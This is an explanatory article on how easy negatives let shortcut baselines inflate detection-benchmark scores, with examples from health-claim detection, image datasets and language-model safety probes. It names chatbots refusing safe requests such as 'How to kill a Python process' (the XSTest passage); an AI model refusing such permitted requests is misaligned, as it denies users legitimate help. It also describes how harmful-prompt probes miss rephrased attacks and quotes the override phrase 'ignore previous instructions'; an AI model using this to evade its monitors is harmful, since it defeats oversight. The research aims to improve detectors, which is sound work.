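# Easy negatives in detection benchmarks: how differences in topic or style let simple baselines win

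## What a detection benchmark measures, and where its negatives come from

A detection benchmark is a collection of labelled examples that researchers use to measure how well a program, called the detector, recognises some target property of a text, an image or a piece of code. The target property might be harmful intent in a request to a chatbot, machine authorship of an essay, or a security flaw in a function. Examples that have the property are positives, and examples that lack it are negatives. The detector receives each example without its label and returns a verdict or a score. A good result shows that the detector can tell the benchmark's positives from its negatives, which it can do using any consistent difference between the two groups.

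Suppose a team wants a detector of false health claims. It collects several hundred false claims about vaccines, diets and cures, and uses the same number of newspaper sports reports as negatives. A program that only looks for words such as "vaccine", "dose" and "vitamin" passes this test easily, even though it has no information about which claims are true. Testing it on true health claims would reveal this, because it flags those as readily as the false ones.

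Every label in the team's benchmark is correct, since a sports report is not a false health claim. But the sports reports differ from the positives in subject, vocabulary and source as well as in the target property, which makes them a lazy negative set. Health vocabulary is therefore a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the benchmark but is not the target property. The usual precaution of holding out part of the data for testing does not help, because a random split puts sports reports in both parts and the shortcut works as well in testing as in training.

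### Scores and baselines

Most detectors return a number for each example, and whoever runs the detector chooses a threshold above which it raises a flag. The true-positive rate is the share of positives that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half:

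$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

Here $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$ are the scores of the positive and the negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. At a fixed threshold, the true-positive rate does not depend on the negatives, but the other two measures do. A team can therefore change those two measures by choosing different negatives, without changing the detector.

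A detector can have a high true-positive rate and still flag many benign items. Skills are installable instruction packages that extend AI agents, and *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a word-count classifier to recognise malicious ones. On a random split, the classifier flagged 9.4% of benign skills. On three sources absent from its training data, it still caught 95.6% of malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of benign ones (340 of 545), and 293 of those false alarms came from a single source. The paper concludes that the classifier was treating unfamiliar conventions in benign skills as signs of malice, which the true-positive rate alone would not have shown.

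That classifier is a surface baseline, a simple classifier that uses only shallow features such as words, length, punctuation or position. The most common kind is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses which words occur and how often but ignores their order. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) tested this kind of baseline on three widely used datasets of software vulnerabilities, training a classifier on word counts without the structure of the code. Other surface baselines don't use words at all. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of AI-written social media posts about disasters, fitted a classifier to seven formatting features. On factual posts, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.733 for the study's main detector, and it gave the most weight to a bare retweet marker.

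A result like that means the main detector's score is no evidence that the detector picks up anything deeper than formatting. The result does not prove that the detector relies on formatting, however.

Language model researchers also use probes as detectors. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a text. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), for instance, one probe is a logistic classifier that reads a frozen model's activations at a single position and estimates whether the prompt is malicious. A probe has far richer features than a word count, but those features include the text's topic, so a probe can learn topic if topic separates the labels.

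### Why the negative class is harder to define

All the positives in a benchmark fit one description, such as "false claims about health", and a collector can search for examples that fit it. The negatives are everything else, which here includes true health claims, sports reports, poems, invoices and questions about the weather. In *Relevance feedback in image retrieval*, a review of search systems that learn from users' ratings, Zhou and Huang (2003) expressed the intuition that positives are alike in some way while "each negative example is negative in its own way". They argued that the few negatives a user supplies are unlikely to represent everything irrelevant, and that an algorithm should not treat positives and negatives as equally good samples.

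Face detection researchers had encountered the same asymmetry in the 1990s. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, easily gathered nearly 1,050 faces from existing databases. For non-faces they had 120 photographs of scenery, which contained more than 146 million windows of the size their neural network examined. They used the network's errors to select from these windows, a procedure they took from Sung and Poggio. They first trained the network with 1,000 images of random pixels as the non-faces. In each later round, they ran it on the scenery, added up to 250 of the windows it had mistaken for faces, and trained it again. A typical run ended with about 8,000 non-faces, most of which an earlier version of the network had misclassified as faces.

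*PEBL* (Yu, Han and Chang, 2004) stated the problem in a general form for text. To build a classifier for personal homepages, one needs a sample of other pages that represents the whole internet excluding homepages. Picking these pages by hand introduces unintended bias. If $P$ is the positive class and $U$ is everything the detector might encounter, the negatives are $U \setminus P$, and defining the target property determines $P$ but not $U$.

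So someone has to choose $U$, and the sensible choice depends on where the detector will be used. On a health forum, nearly every post is about health, so sports reports are irrelevant as negatives. On a general social network, sports reports and true health claims both belong among the negatives, so a benchmark that uses only sports reports is flawed.

### Where negatives come from

Few teams draw a sample from $U$. Most use negatives that are easy to get, and how they get them tends to determine which shortcut the benchmark contains.

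The easiest negatives to collect are the examples nobody has labelled, but some of these are positives. In Yu and colleagues' example of a hospital database, the patients with a diagnosis are positives, but the rest are not all healthy, because many were never tested. Whether an example gets labelled also depends partly on how much attention it received. If fact-checkers mostly rate claims that have spread widely, the unrated claims will be obscure ones, and a detector can do well by estimating popularity. Wang and colleagues set aside 45,966 of their 48,217 candidate benign skills because the evidence that they were benign was too weak. For some, the only evidence was that a marketplace had never flagged them or that an automated scanner had passed them. If the team had kept the skills the scanner passed as negatives, their benchmark would partly have measured agreement with the scanner.

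A second option is to borrow the negatives from another source. Builders of security benchmarks often have little choice, because many attack collections contain no benign examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, lists AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, as 100% malicious and a set of prompt-engineering examples as 0% malicious. It notes that such single-class datasets "enable trivial shortcut learning". Wang and colleagues took their malicious skills from eleven collections, six of which supplied no benign skill that met their standard. *Prompted to Discriminate* scored the malicious prompts from nine benchmarks against one shared benign pool that includes prompts from four datasets of ordinary chat and instructions.

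When negatives are borrowed from a different source, anything that the texts of one source have in common can predict the label, including subject, house style, length, markup and period. The ISOT corpus of real and fake news is built this way, with real articles from one group of publishers and fake ones from another. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports a score of 0.9814 within ISOT after exact duplicates were removed, but performance near chance on LIAR, a separate benchmark of statements with truth ratings. One outside benchmark is not enough to separate the effect of the publishers from that of the change in material, but a detector that had learned to recognise falsehood should have done better on LIAR.

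Finally, a team can have people or a language model write its negatives. This gives the team control over the topic, but the writer's habits can reveal the label. If a language model writes the true health claims and the false ones come from the web, a detector can succeed by recognising the model's prose. The labels are also less certain, because a text may take its label from the instruction or original it was based on, without anyone checking the result. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input). All its benign examples are paraphrases written by a language model, and each keeps the label of its original. The paper therefore cautions that its false-positive rates on these examples describe paraphrased text, not audited originals.

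Teams combine these methods. The training data for *Shieldstral* (2026), a safety classifier, include safe pictures from general image-recognition datasets, because moderation datasets were small. They also include near-miss questions that a language model generated from neighbouring categories of violation.

### Negative set bias

The name for the problem, "negative set bias", comes from image recognition. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros tested whether a program could tell which of twelve popular photograph collections a picture came from. A simple classifier was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. When they used only cars cropped from the pictures in five collections, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing, so the collections evidently had recognisable signatures even when the object was the same. Torralba and Efros listed negative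 set bias among the likely causes. A dataset's negatives define what counts as the rest of the world, and an unrepresentative set can produce overconfident classifiers. They thought this cause received the least attention.

For each of six datasets, they trained one detector for cars and another for people, using that dataset's own positives and negatives. They then tested each detector twice on the same positives from that dataset, first with the dataset's own negatives and then with negatives from all six datasets combined. They kept the number of negatives the same so that chance performance would not change.

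| Dataset | Cars: own negatives | Cars: combined negatives | People: own negatives | People: combined negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 |
| LabelMe | 62.4 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 58.0 |
| PASCAL | 56.3 | 47.1 | 53.8 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet | 60.5 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MSRC | 74.5 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 71.5 |

Scores for SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL fell by 15% to 22%. Evidently, some images in the other datasets resembled cars or people in ways that the dataset's own negatives did not. ImageNet's score did not fall, which Torralba and Efros attributed to the variety of its negatives. MSRC's score fell by 6% or 7% and Caltech-101's did not change, and they thought this was because both datasets were too easy.

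A stable score under new negatives is not enough to show that a benchmark is sound. The positives in Caltech-101 were so distinctive that changing the negatives made no difference to the score, yet a car detector trained on it was among the worst at finding cars in other collections.

Torralba and Efros also proposed adding negatives from other datasets as a remedy. This needs more care in training than in their test, where the detectors had never seen the outside negatives and so could not have learned to recognise their source. A detector trained on borrowed negatives can learn to do so. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) still found this fault in a Russian corpus of human and machine-written texts, where no source supplied both classes and the identity of the source alone gave a median AUROC of 1.0.

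The 2011 paper also considers whether a dataset's negatives are sufficient to make a classifier learn the right features. Nearly all photographs of boats contain water, so a "lazy classifier" can find boats by finding water unless the negatives include many rivers, lakes and seas without boats. The paper passes on Mark Everingham's suggestion for finding such pictures. A dataset's builders would run a few standard algorithms, such as a bag-of-words model (which for images counts small visual patterns), over a very large unlabelled collection and keep the pictures flagged as positives. People would then remove the real positives. For the health detector, this means running the vocabulary classifier over a large amount of unlabelled text and removing the false claims by hand from the passages it flags, which leaves largely true writing about health. The paper acknowledges that a dataset built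 this way is biased against the algorithms that selected it.

Negatives of this kind are hard negatives, which resemble the positives closely enough that shortcuts do not separate the two. Under the instructions for *MM-BRIGHT* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, a negative passage must be on the query's topic but not help to answer it, so a passage about cooking cannot be a negative for a query about Python programming. Hard negatives matter in training as well. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), a text encoder reached a mean AUROC of 0.705 when its training negatives were answers to unrelated questions, and 0.759 when they were wrong answers to the same question. The training set of *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a safety filter for AI agents, also includes easier negatives, taken from other risk areas and ordinary harmless inputs, and caps the hard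 negatives at the number of positives.

A matched negative is a hard negative paired with a particular positive so that the two share named features such as topic, length and format. For example, the false health claim "Antibiotics cure influenza" could be a positive. Any true sentence about medicine could serve as a hard negative for it, but the true sentence "Antibiotics cure strep throat" is a matched negative because it also has the same subject, the same form and almost the same length.

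## How easy negatives raise a score

Suppose the team in the health example mixes some true health claims in with its sports reports. Call the share of true health claims among the negatives $h$. Any detector has one false-positive rate on the sports reports, which are the easy negatives, and another on the true health claims, which are the hard ones. The benchmark's false-positive rate (FPR) is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind is:

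$$\text{FPR} = (1-h)\,\text{FPR}_{\text{easy}} + h\,\text{FPR}_{\text{hard}}$$

Suppose a detector looks only for health vocabulary. It flags 95% of the false health claims and, because it can't tell true claims from false ones, 95% of the true ones. It also flags 2% of the sports reports, perhaps because they discuss injuries. If $h$ is 2%, its false-positive rate is $0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 0.95 = 0.0386$, or about 3.9%. The table shows its results for three values of $h$, with accuracy calculated for equal numbers of positives and negatives.

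| True health claims among the negatives | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 95.6% |
| 20% | 20.6% | 87.2% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 50.0% |

The detector is the same in every row. Suppose the team tests it at $h$ = 2% and then installs it on a social network where $h$ is 20% and 50 of every 1,000 posts are false health claims. The team would expect about 37 false alarms per 1,000 posts based on the benchmark, but moderators would get about 196, along with 47 or 48 correct flags.

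AUROC mixes in the same way. It compares a random positive with a random negative, and that negative is a hard one with probability $h$. The positives stay the same, so

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-h)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{easy}} + h\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{hard}}$$

If a fraction $h$ of the negatives are hard, a detector that separates the easy negatives perfectly and guesses on the hard ones has an AUROC of $1 - h/2$. At $h$ = 2% that is 0.99, so a detector can score 0.99 without being able to tell true health claims from false ones.

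*A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS* (2026) uses this special case to calculate a ceiling for a planet detector's score. The paper estimates that 42.1% of its real negatives are blends, signals mixed with the light of a neighbouring star, which the detector cannot distinguish from planets. This gives a ceiling of 0.79. After training on real negatives, the detector scored 0.80 ± 0.06. The paper calls this a consistency check rather than a strong test because both numbers are uncertain.

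A team can avoid averaging easy and hard negatives together by reporting a separate false-match rate for each kind. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) reports these rates for programs that decide whether two company names belong to the same corporate family. A method that compares short runs of letters wrongly matched 0.0% of random pairs, 4.6% of pairs that shared a distinctive word, and 3.2% of pairs that shared a blocking key, a rough code that practical systems use to choose which names to compare. Those systems discard most random pairs before the comparison starts, so a benchmark of random pairs would overstate the precision that users get.

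The difference can be much larger. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, tested a classifier that flagged 16.6% of a benchmark's own valid arguments but 58.9% of valid arguments that used the same patterns of reasoning as the fallacies. Such arguments were rare in the benchmarks the paper sampled, so they had little effect on the reported rate. Singh and colleagues argue that how often a deployed detector meets these arguments is irrelevant, because the reported rate does not predict how the detector will perform on them. That is right about the hard negatives themselves, but predicting the total number of false alarms still requires knowing $h$ where the detector will run.

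Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that a study can misrepresent a diagnostic test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. The article uses "effect" instead of the older term "spectrum bias" because a test's performance actually varies between groups of people. A detector's false-positive rate similarly depends on the mix of negatives, so there is no single correct rate.

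### Why training favours the topic

So far the detector was fixed. A team usually trains its detector on negatives from the same collection, and a classifier that learns from lazy negatives will learn the topic. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, shows this in a few lines of arithmetic. It measures how often each feature $x_i$ occurs in each class and adds up the logarithms of the ratios:

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_i \ln\frac{P(x_i \mid +)}{P(x_i \mid -)}$$

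A naive Bayes classifier flags a text if its score is above zero. The method is "naive" because it treats the features as independent within each class. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the first term of the score is zero.

In this example, the classifier uses two features. The first is whether the text contains a health word, as 95% of positives and, at $h$ = 2%, 3.86% of negatives do. The second is a real cue of falsehood, such as the promise of a guaranteed cure, which occurs in 60% of positives and 10% of negatives of either kind. The health word adds $\ln(0.95/0.0386) = 3.20$ to the score, and the real cue adds $\ln(0.60/0.10) = 1.79$. A missing cue contributes $\ln(0.40/0.90) = -0.81$, and a missing health word contributes $-2.96$.

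| Health word | Real cue | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | +4.99 | flag |
| present | absent | +2.39 | flag |
| absent | present | −1.16 | pass |
| absent | absent | −3.77 | pass |

A true health claim without the cue falls in the second row, so the classifier flags it and estimates a 92% probability that it is false. The classifier has measured the cue correctly, but every verdict in the table depends only on the health word. On this benchmark, it therefore gives the same verdicts as the pure topic detector and also scores 95.6%. A classifier that used only the cue would score 75%.

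If the team replaces the negatives with matched ones, the health word occurs in 95% of both classes, so its weight is $\ln 1 = 0$. The true claim without the cue now scores −0.81 and passes. Accuracy on the new benchmark is 75%, about 20 points below the old score, but the new classifier is better at separating true health claims from false ones, a task on which the old one was 50% accurate.

A neural network often finds no better rule than Naive Bayes, even though it can combine features that Naive Bayes weighs separately. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why. A network trained to predict labels first learns the shortcut, which works on most examples. Its error on those examples is then so small that further training on them teaches it little else. On the minority where the shortcut fails, the network can overfit to individual examples instead of learning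 the real features.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) makes parts of this account precise. It analyses a two-layer network that learns from long lists of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry predicts it alone. The third entry is a shortcut that agrees with the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The paper proves that the network learns the shortcut first, at an exponential rate, and that the shortcut then suppresses the correct rule. By the time the network would have learned the rule from data without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on the rest.

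The final part of the proof requires $\lambda$ to shrink towards zero as the lists get longer. For a constant $\lambda$, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the correct rule but also keeps the shortcut. The health benchmark at $h$ = 2% is closer to the extreme case than to a balanced one, since classifying by the health word alone is wrong for only 4.4% of its examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, in a different simplified setting, that a network learns the spurious feature faster than the real one early in training. Neither proof covers the large pretrained language models now used as detectors, so evidence about those models has to come from experiments.

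### Why a held-out split gives no warning

After a random split of the health benchmark, the health word occurs in about 95% of positives and 3.86% of negatives in both the training and test sets, so the topic rule scores about 95.6% on both. Collecting more data the same way gives a more precise estimate of the same inflated score.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* describes this as the difference between benchmark risk and deployment risk. Benchmark risk is the expected error on texts drawn the way the benchmark was drawn, and deployment risk is the expected error on the texts the detector will be used on. A held-out split estimates benchmark risk. In the paper's study of the ISOT news corpus, a small language model reached an F1 of 0.9995 on validation articles from its training topics (F1 combines the true-positive rate with the share of flags that are correct). On articles about other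 topics, its F1 was 0.689, even after an adjustment for the different proportion of fake articles. A linear word-based model scored 0.943 under the same conditions, so the more powerful model depended more on its training topics here. Similarly, in *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe's AUROC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from its training sources and 0.912 on prompts from other sources.

This failure is a form of shortcut learning, a term that Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They distinguish rules that fit only the training data from rules that also work on new data from the same distribution. The second group includes both shortcuts and the rule the designers intended, and only a test on systematically different data can separate the two.

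Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but it could have done so by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. When the researchers varied location independently of shape, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned location. They note that a convolutional network would have avoided this shortcut because its design makes location hard to use. The shortcut a detector learns therefore depends on its design as well as on the data.

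*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. Given the core part, the spurious part still carries information about the label $y$ in training, but none in deployment:

$$\text{training: } z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \qquad \text{deployment: } z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}}$$

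The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". By this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on where the detector will run. The health word is spurious on a health forum, but on a general social network it still carries some information, though much less than in the benchmark.

A test can expose a shortcut by changing how the shortcut relates to the label. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) does this with 582 biographies that a model must sort into two occupations, where gender is the shortcut. In the first version of the test, 276 of the 291 people in one occupation are men and 276 of the 291 in the other are women. These proportions match the training data, and a random held-out split would provide only this version. The second version reverses the proportions, and the third makes gender independent of occupation. All three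 use the same biographies, with some edited to change the gender. A model that used only gender would score about 95%, 5% and 50% respectively, while a model that ignored gender should do about equally well on all three.

### Competency problems and a test for single words

A team can also look for shortcuts in the data before it trains anything. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a strict standard, arguing that no single word in a test of language understanding should give any information about the label. "Amazing" often appears in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader judges the word in context. They define a competency problem as one in which every feature leaves the labels equally likely. With two labels, $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every word $x_i$.

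To show how data come to violate this standard, they model a biased collector. The collector starts from texts that meet the standard but, on seeing a particular word with a negative label, discards the text with probability $r$ and draws another. Among the remaining texts that contain the word, the share of positives is

$$\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

A collector who discards 18% of these texts produces a share of 55%. More data from the same collector will not bring it back to 50%, and it will make the deviation easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues measure the deviation with a standard statistical test. If a word appears $n$ times and a share $\hat p$ of those appearances carry a given label, then

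$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $p_0$ is the share expected without bias. For a share of 55% against an expected 50%, $z$ is 1 after 100 appearances and 10 after 10,000.

They applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They tested 28,000 words, with a strict correction for the number of tests, and found that a very large number of them predicted a label. Some, such as "nobody", were words that earlier studies had identified. Others, such as "for" and "there", were common words only weakly associated with a label.

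These slight preferences seem to affect trained models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher when the word had a strong statistical link to that label than when the link was weak. They caution that single words are unnatural inputs and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

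Later benchmark builders have used the test to compare datasets. *ToMATO* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about other people's mental states, had the fewest word-level correlations of the four compared. The paper flagged words whose $z$ fell outside ±1.96, as about one word in twenty would by chance.

In the health benchmark, the test would flag the shortcut. With 500 positives and 500 negatives at $h$ = 2%, about 494 texts contain the health word and 96% of those are positives, which gives a $z$ of about 20. But the test doesn't distinguish shortcuts from legitimate cues, because it would flag the real cue too. That cue appears in 350 texts, 86% of them positives, so its $z$ is about 13.

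### When a predictive word is legitimate

The main objection to the standard is that words can predict labels without anything that should be called bias, as *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows. Suppose 10% of positive reviews and 10% of negative reviews use a negation, as in "the pizza wasn't disappointing" and "the pizza wasn't great". Then words like "great" appear in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. To make both the adjectives and the negations uninformative, half the reviews with each label would have to contain a negation, which isn't true of any natural collection of reviews.

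A word can also affect the label without predicting it on its own. In that perfectly balanced collection, this is true of both "great" and "wasn't", since changing either one reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that statistics cannot identify the harmful correlations without knowledge of the subject. He recommends concentrating on words that predict the label but could be replaced without changing it, such as the name of the food in a restaurant review.

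In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) make a similar distinction with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes when someone replaces the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it produces the label. A director's name in a film review has a low probability of both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model should use it together with its context. In the claim "Antibiotics cure influenza", the word "influenza" is necessary because replacing it with "strep throat" makes the claim true, so a detector needs to use the names of diseases.

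These features are harder to test. To keep the word but change the label, a tester has to change something else in the text, which may introduce a new difficulty. Joshi and colleagues tested a language model on sentence pairs that shared most of their words but whose second sentence did not follow from the first. The model was right on 93.6% of such pairs from the dataset it was trained on, but on only 56.2% of those from a challenge set, which used grammatical constructions that were rare in training. So a low score on hard examples is not always caused by the shortcut they were meant to expose.

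Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that a model can still find shortcuts when single words are balanced across labels. In their four-phrase training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with each label, but a model can memorise the pairs and then misjudge "not very good". Real corpora have the same problem on a larger scale. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* reports that a linear classifier still had an F1 of 0.926 on the ISOT corpus after the 1,000 most heavily weighted words were deleted. Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn from, because the meaning is in the combinations.

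Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable, because a reader with little context has to rely on what is usually true. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately, and object to it only as evidence that a machine understands language. Builders of detectors often want both accurate classification and evidence of understanding. On the social network described above, a rule that flags every post with the real cue would catch 30 of the 50 false health claims per 1,000 posts and raise 95 false alarms. If the rule also requires a health word, it catches 28 or 29 and raises about 20 false alarms. The topic is useful there because most of the network's posts are about something else, but it doesn't help separate true health claims from false ones. Only the false-alarm rate on true health claims measures that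 ability.

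## Topic and vocabulary: harmful requests, abusive language and deception

Researchers often train detectors of harmful requests using negatives from datasets of everyday instructions or factual questions, which differ from the harmful requests in topic and wording as well as intent. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated what probes learn from such training data.

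### Harmful requests and everyday instructions

They took harmful prompts from seven collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and harmless prompts from two collections of instructions (Alpaca and Dolly) and two of factual questions (SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions). They ran the prompts through a language model and recorded its activations at the last token (word or word fragment) of each prompt. For each pairing of a harmful and a harmless collection, they trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, on the activations from 80% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was consistently above 98%.

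Wang and colleagues then trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same prompts, using counts of single words and short word sequences. Their accuracies were between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Word counts separate the collections almost as well as the activations do, so the scores are no evidence that the probes detect harmful intent. Even activations from the first layer, where a model has barely begun to combine words, gave accuracies of 94% to 98%.

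The probes did far worse on new collections. Wang and colleagues trained them on Alpaca and one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three collections not used in training. Across seven models, the probes flagged 0% to 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench. They also flagged 4.8% to 20.8% of the harmless prompts in Dolly.

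Of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions, six flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts in Dolly than of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. The probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged 10.2% of Dolly and nothing in HarmBench. Reduced sensitivity to unfamiliar text cannot explain this by itself, because a probe that was only less sensitive would still flag harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. Sentence form may be the reason. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of commands, so a probe could separate them by flagging questions. It would then miss harmful commands and flag some of Dolly's harmless questions. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

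Probes trained on a wider range of sources transfer better. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of about 0.81 on HarmBench without training on it. This rose to about 0.91 when the researchers appended an instruction asking the model to classify the prompt. AUROC measures ranking, whereas Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, so the results are compatible. The benign pool also contains ordinary chat, so topic may still contribute to the ranking. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much as "malicious" and "benign" did. The paper does not claim that its probe detects harmfulness itself.

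### Replacing the harmful content

Wang and colleagues next asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content in each prompt with something harmless while keeping the prompt's grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then gave the rewritten prompts to probes trained on the original harmful prompts and either Alpaca or Dolly.

The correct label for a replaced prompt is "benign", so the probes' accuracy of 8% to 37% on these prompts means they flagged 63% to 92% of them. The paper's wording obscures this by describing the drop as a failure that occurs once the harmful content is gone. A table caption also says that the probes keep their high accuracy on the replaced prompts, which the numbers in the table contradict.

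GPT-4o then reworded the replaced prompts while keeping their harmless meaning. The table gives results for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set. It shows the share of harmless versions that the probes flagged, converted from accuracy.

| Model | Source of harmful prompts | Accuracy on original data | Replaced prompts flagged | Paraphrased prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
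| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The replaced prompts are matched negatives because each has the same sentence frame and length as a harmful prompt. The probes flagged most of them, so something other than harmful intent must be enough to trigger a flag. Wang and colleagues attribute these flags to "instructional patterns", meaning the structure and phrasing of the request.

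The paraphrases support that reading less firmly than the table suggests, because they change several things at once. The instructions to GPT-4o were to use harmless words that sound or look like the harmful ones, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Some replaced prompts are therefore odd English, and paraphrasing may remove the oddity along with the sentence frame. Paraphrasing also introduces GPT-4o's style. Alpaca's instructions came from a language model too, so the paraphrases may have passed partly because they resembled the harmless training data.

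### Whether the data or the activations are at fault

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. They found similar failures when they replaced the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network, used activations from other layers, and tested models without instruction training. But they did not vary the kind of negatives. The training data contained no harmless requests in the sentence frames of harmful ones, so training never penalized a probe for relying on the frame. Even a classifier with perfect information about harmful intent could have learned to rely on the frame from these data, for the same reason that the naive Bayes example above relied on the health word.

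The training data may therefore explain the experiments' results at least as much as the activations do. Separating the two effects requires changing the negatives while keeping everything else the same. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) did this for a related task in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. Adding matched negatives to the training data cut the false-alarm rate on injection-free conversations from 41–80% to 4–27%.

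Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models whether each prompt was harmful. The models were right on 96.5% to 99.8% of prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, and on at least 99.8% in Alpaca and Dolly. They infer that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. This inference has some support, because the models cannot have learned a shortcut from the probes' training data. However, the test has the same easy negatives as the first experiment, so a model that reacted only to alarming words could also do well. It would have been better to test the models on the replaced prompts.

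The paper's visualisation has a similar limitation. Wang and colleagues plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and the harmful and replaced prompts fell into the same clusters. But harmfulness could lie along a direction in which the data vary little. A classifier could still use that direction even though the plot leaves it out.

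### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Hard negatives can also keep the alarming vocabulary but change the meaning. *XSTest* (2023) contains safe prompts of this kind, such as "How to kill a Python process", alongside unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts, so the probes reacted to individual words as well as to sentence frames.

XSTest tests whether chatbots refuse safe requests, and it attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to certain words and phrases. One Llama 2 set-up in the study dismissed questions about how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack as "not meaningful", while another answered them. Changing the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) could influence this behaviour, but not consistently enough to guarantee safety without excessive refusals.

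For prompt injection, the words most likely to cause trouble are those common in attacks, such as "ignore" in "ignore previous instructions". Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a set of harmless prompts around such words, called NotInject. They first ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and calculated the difference for each word $w$:

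$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w)$$

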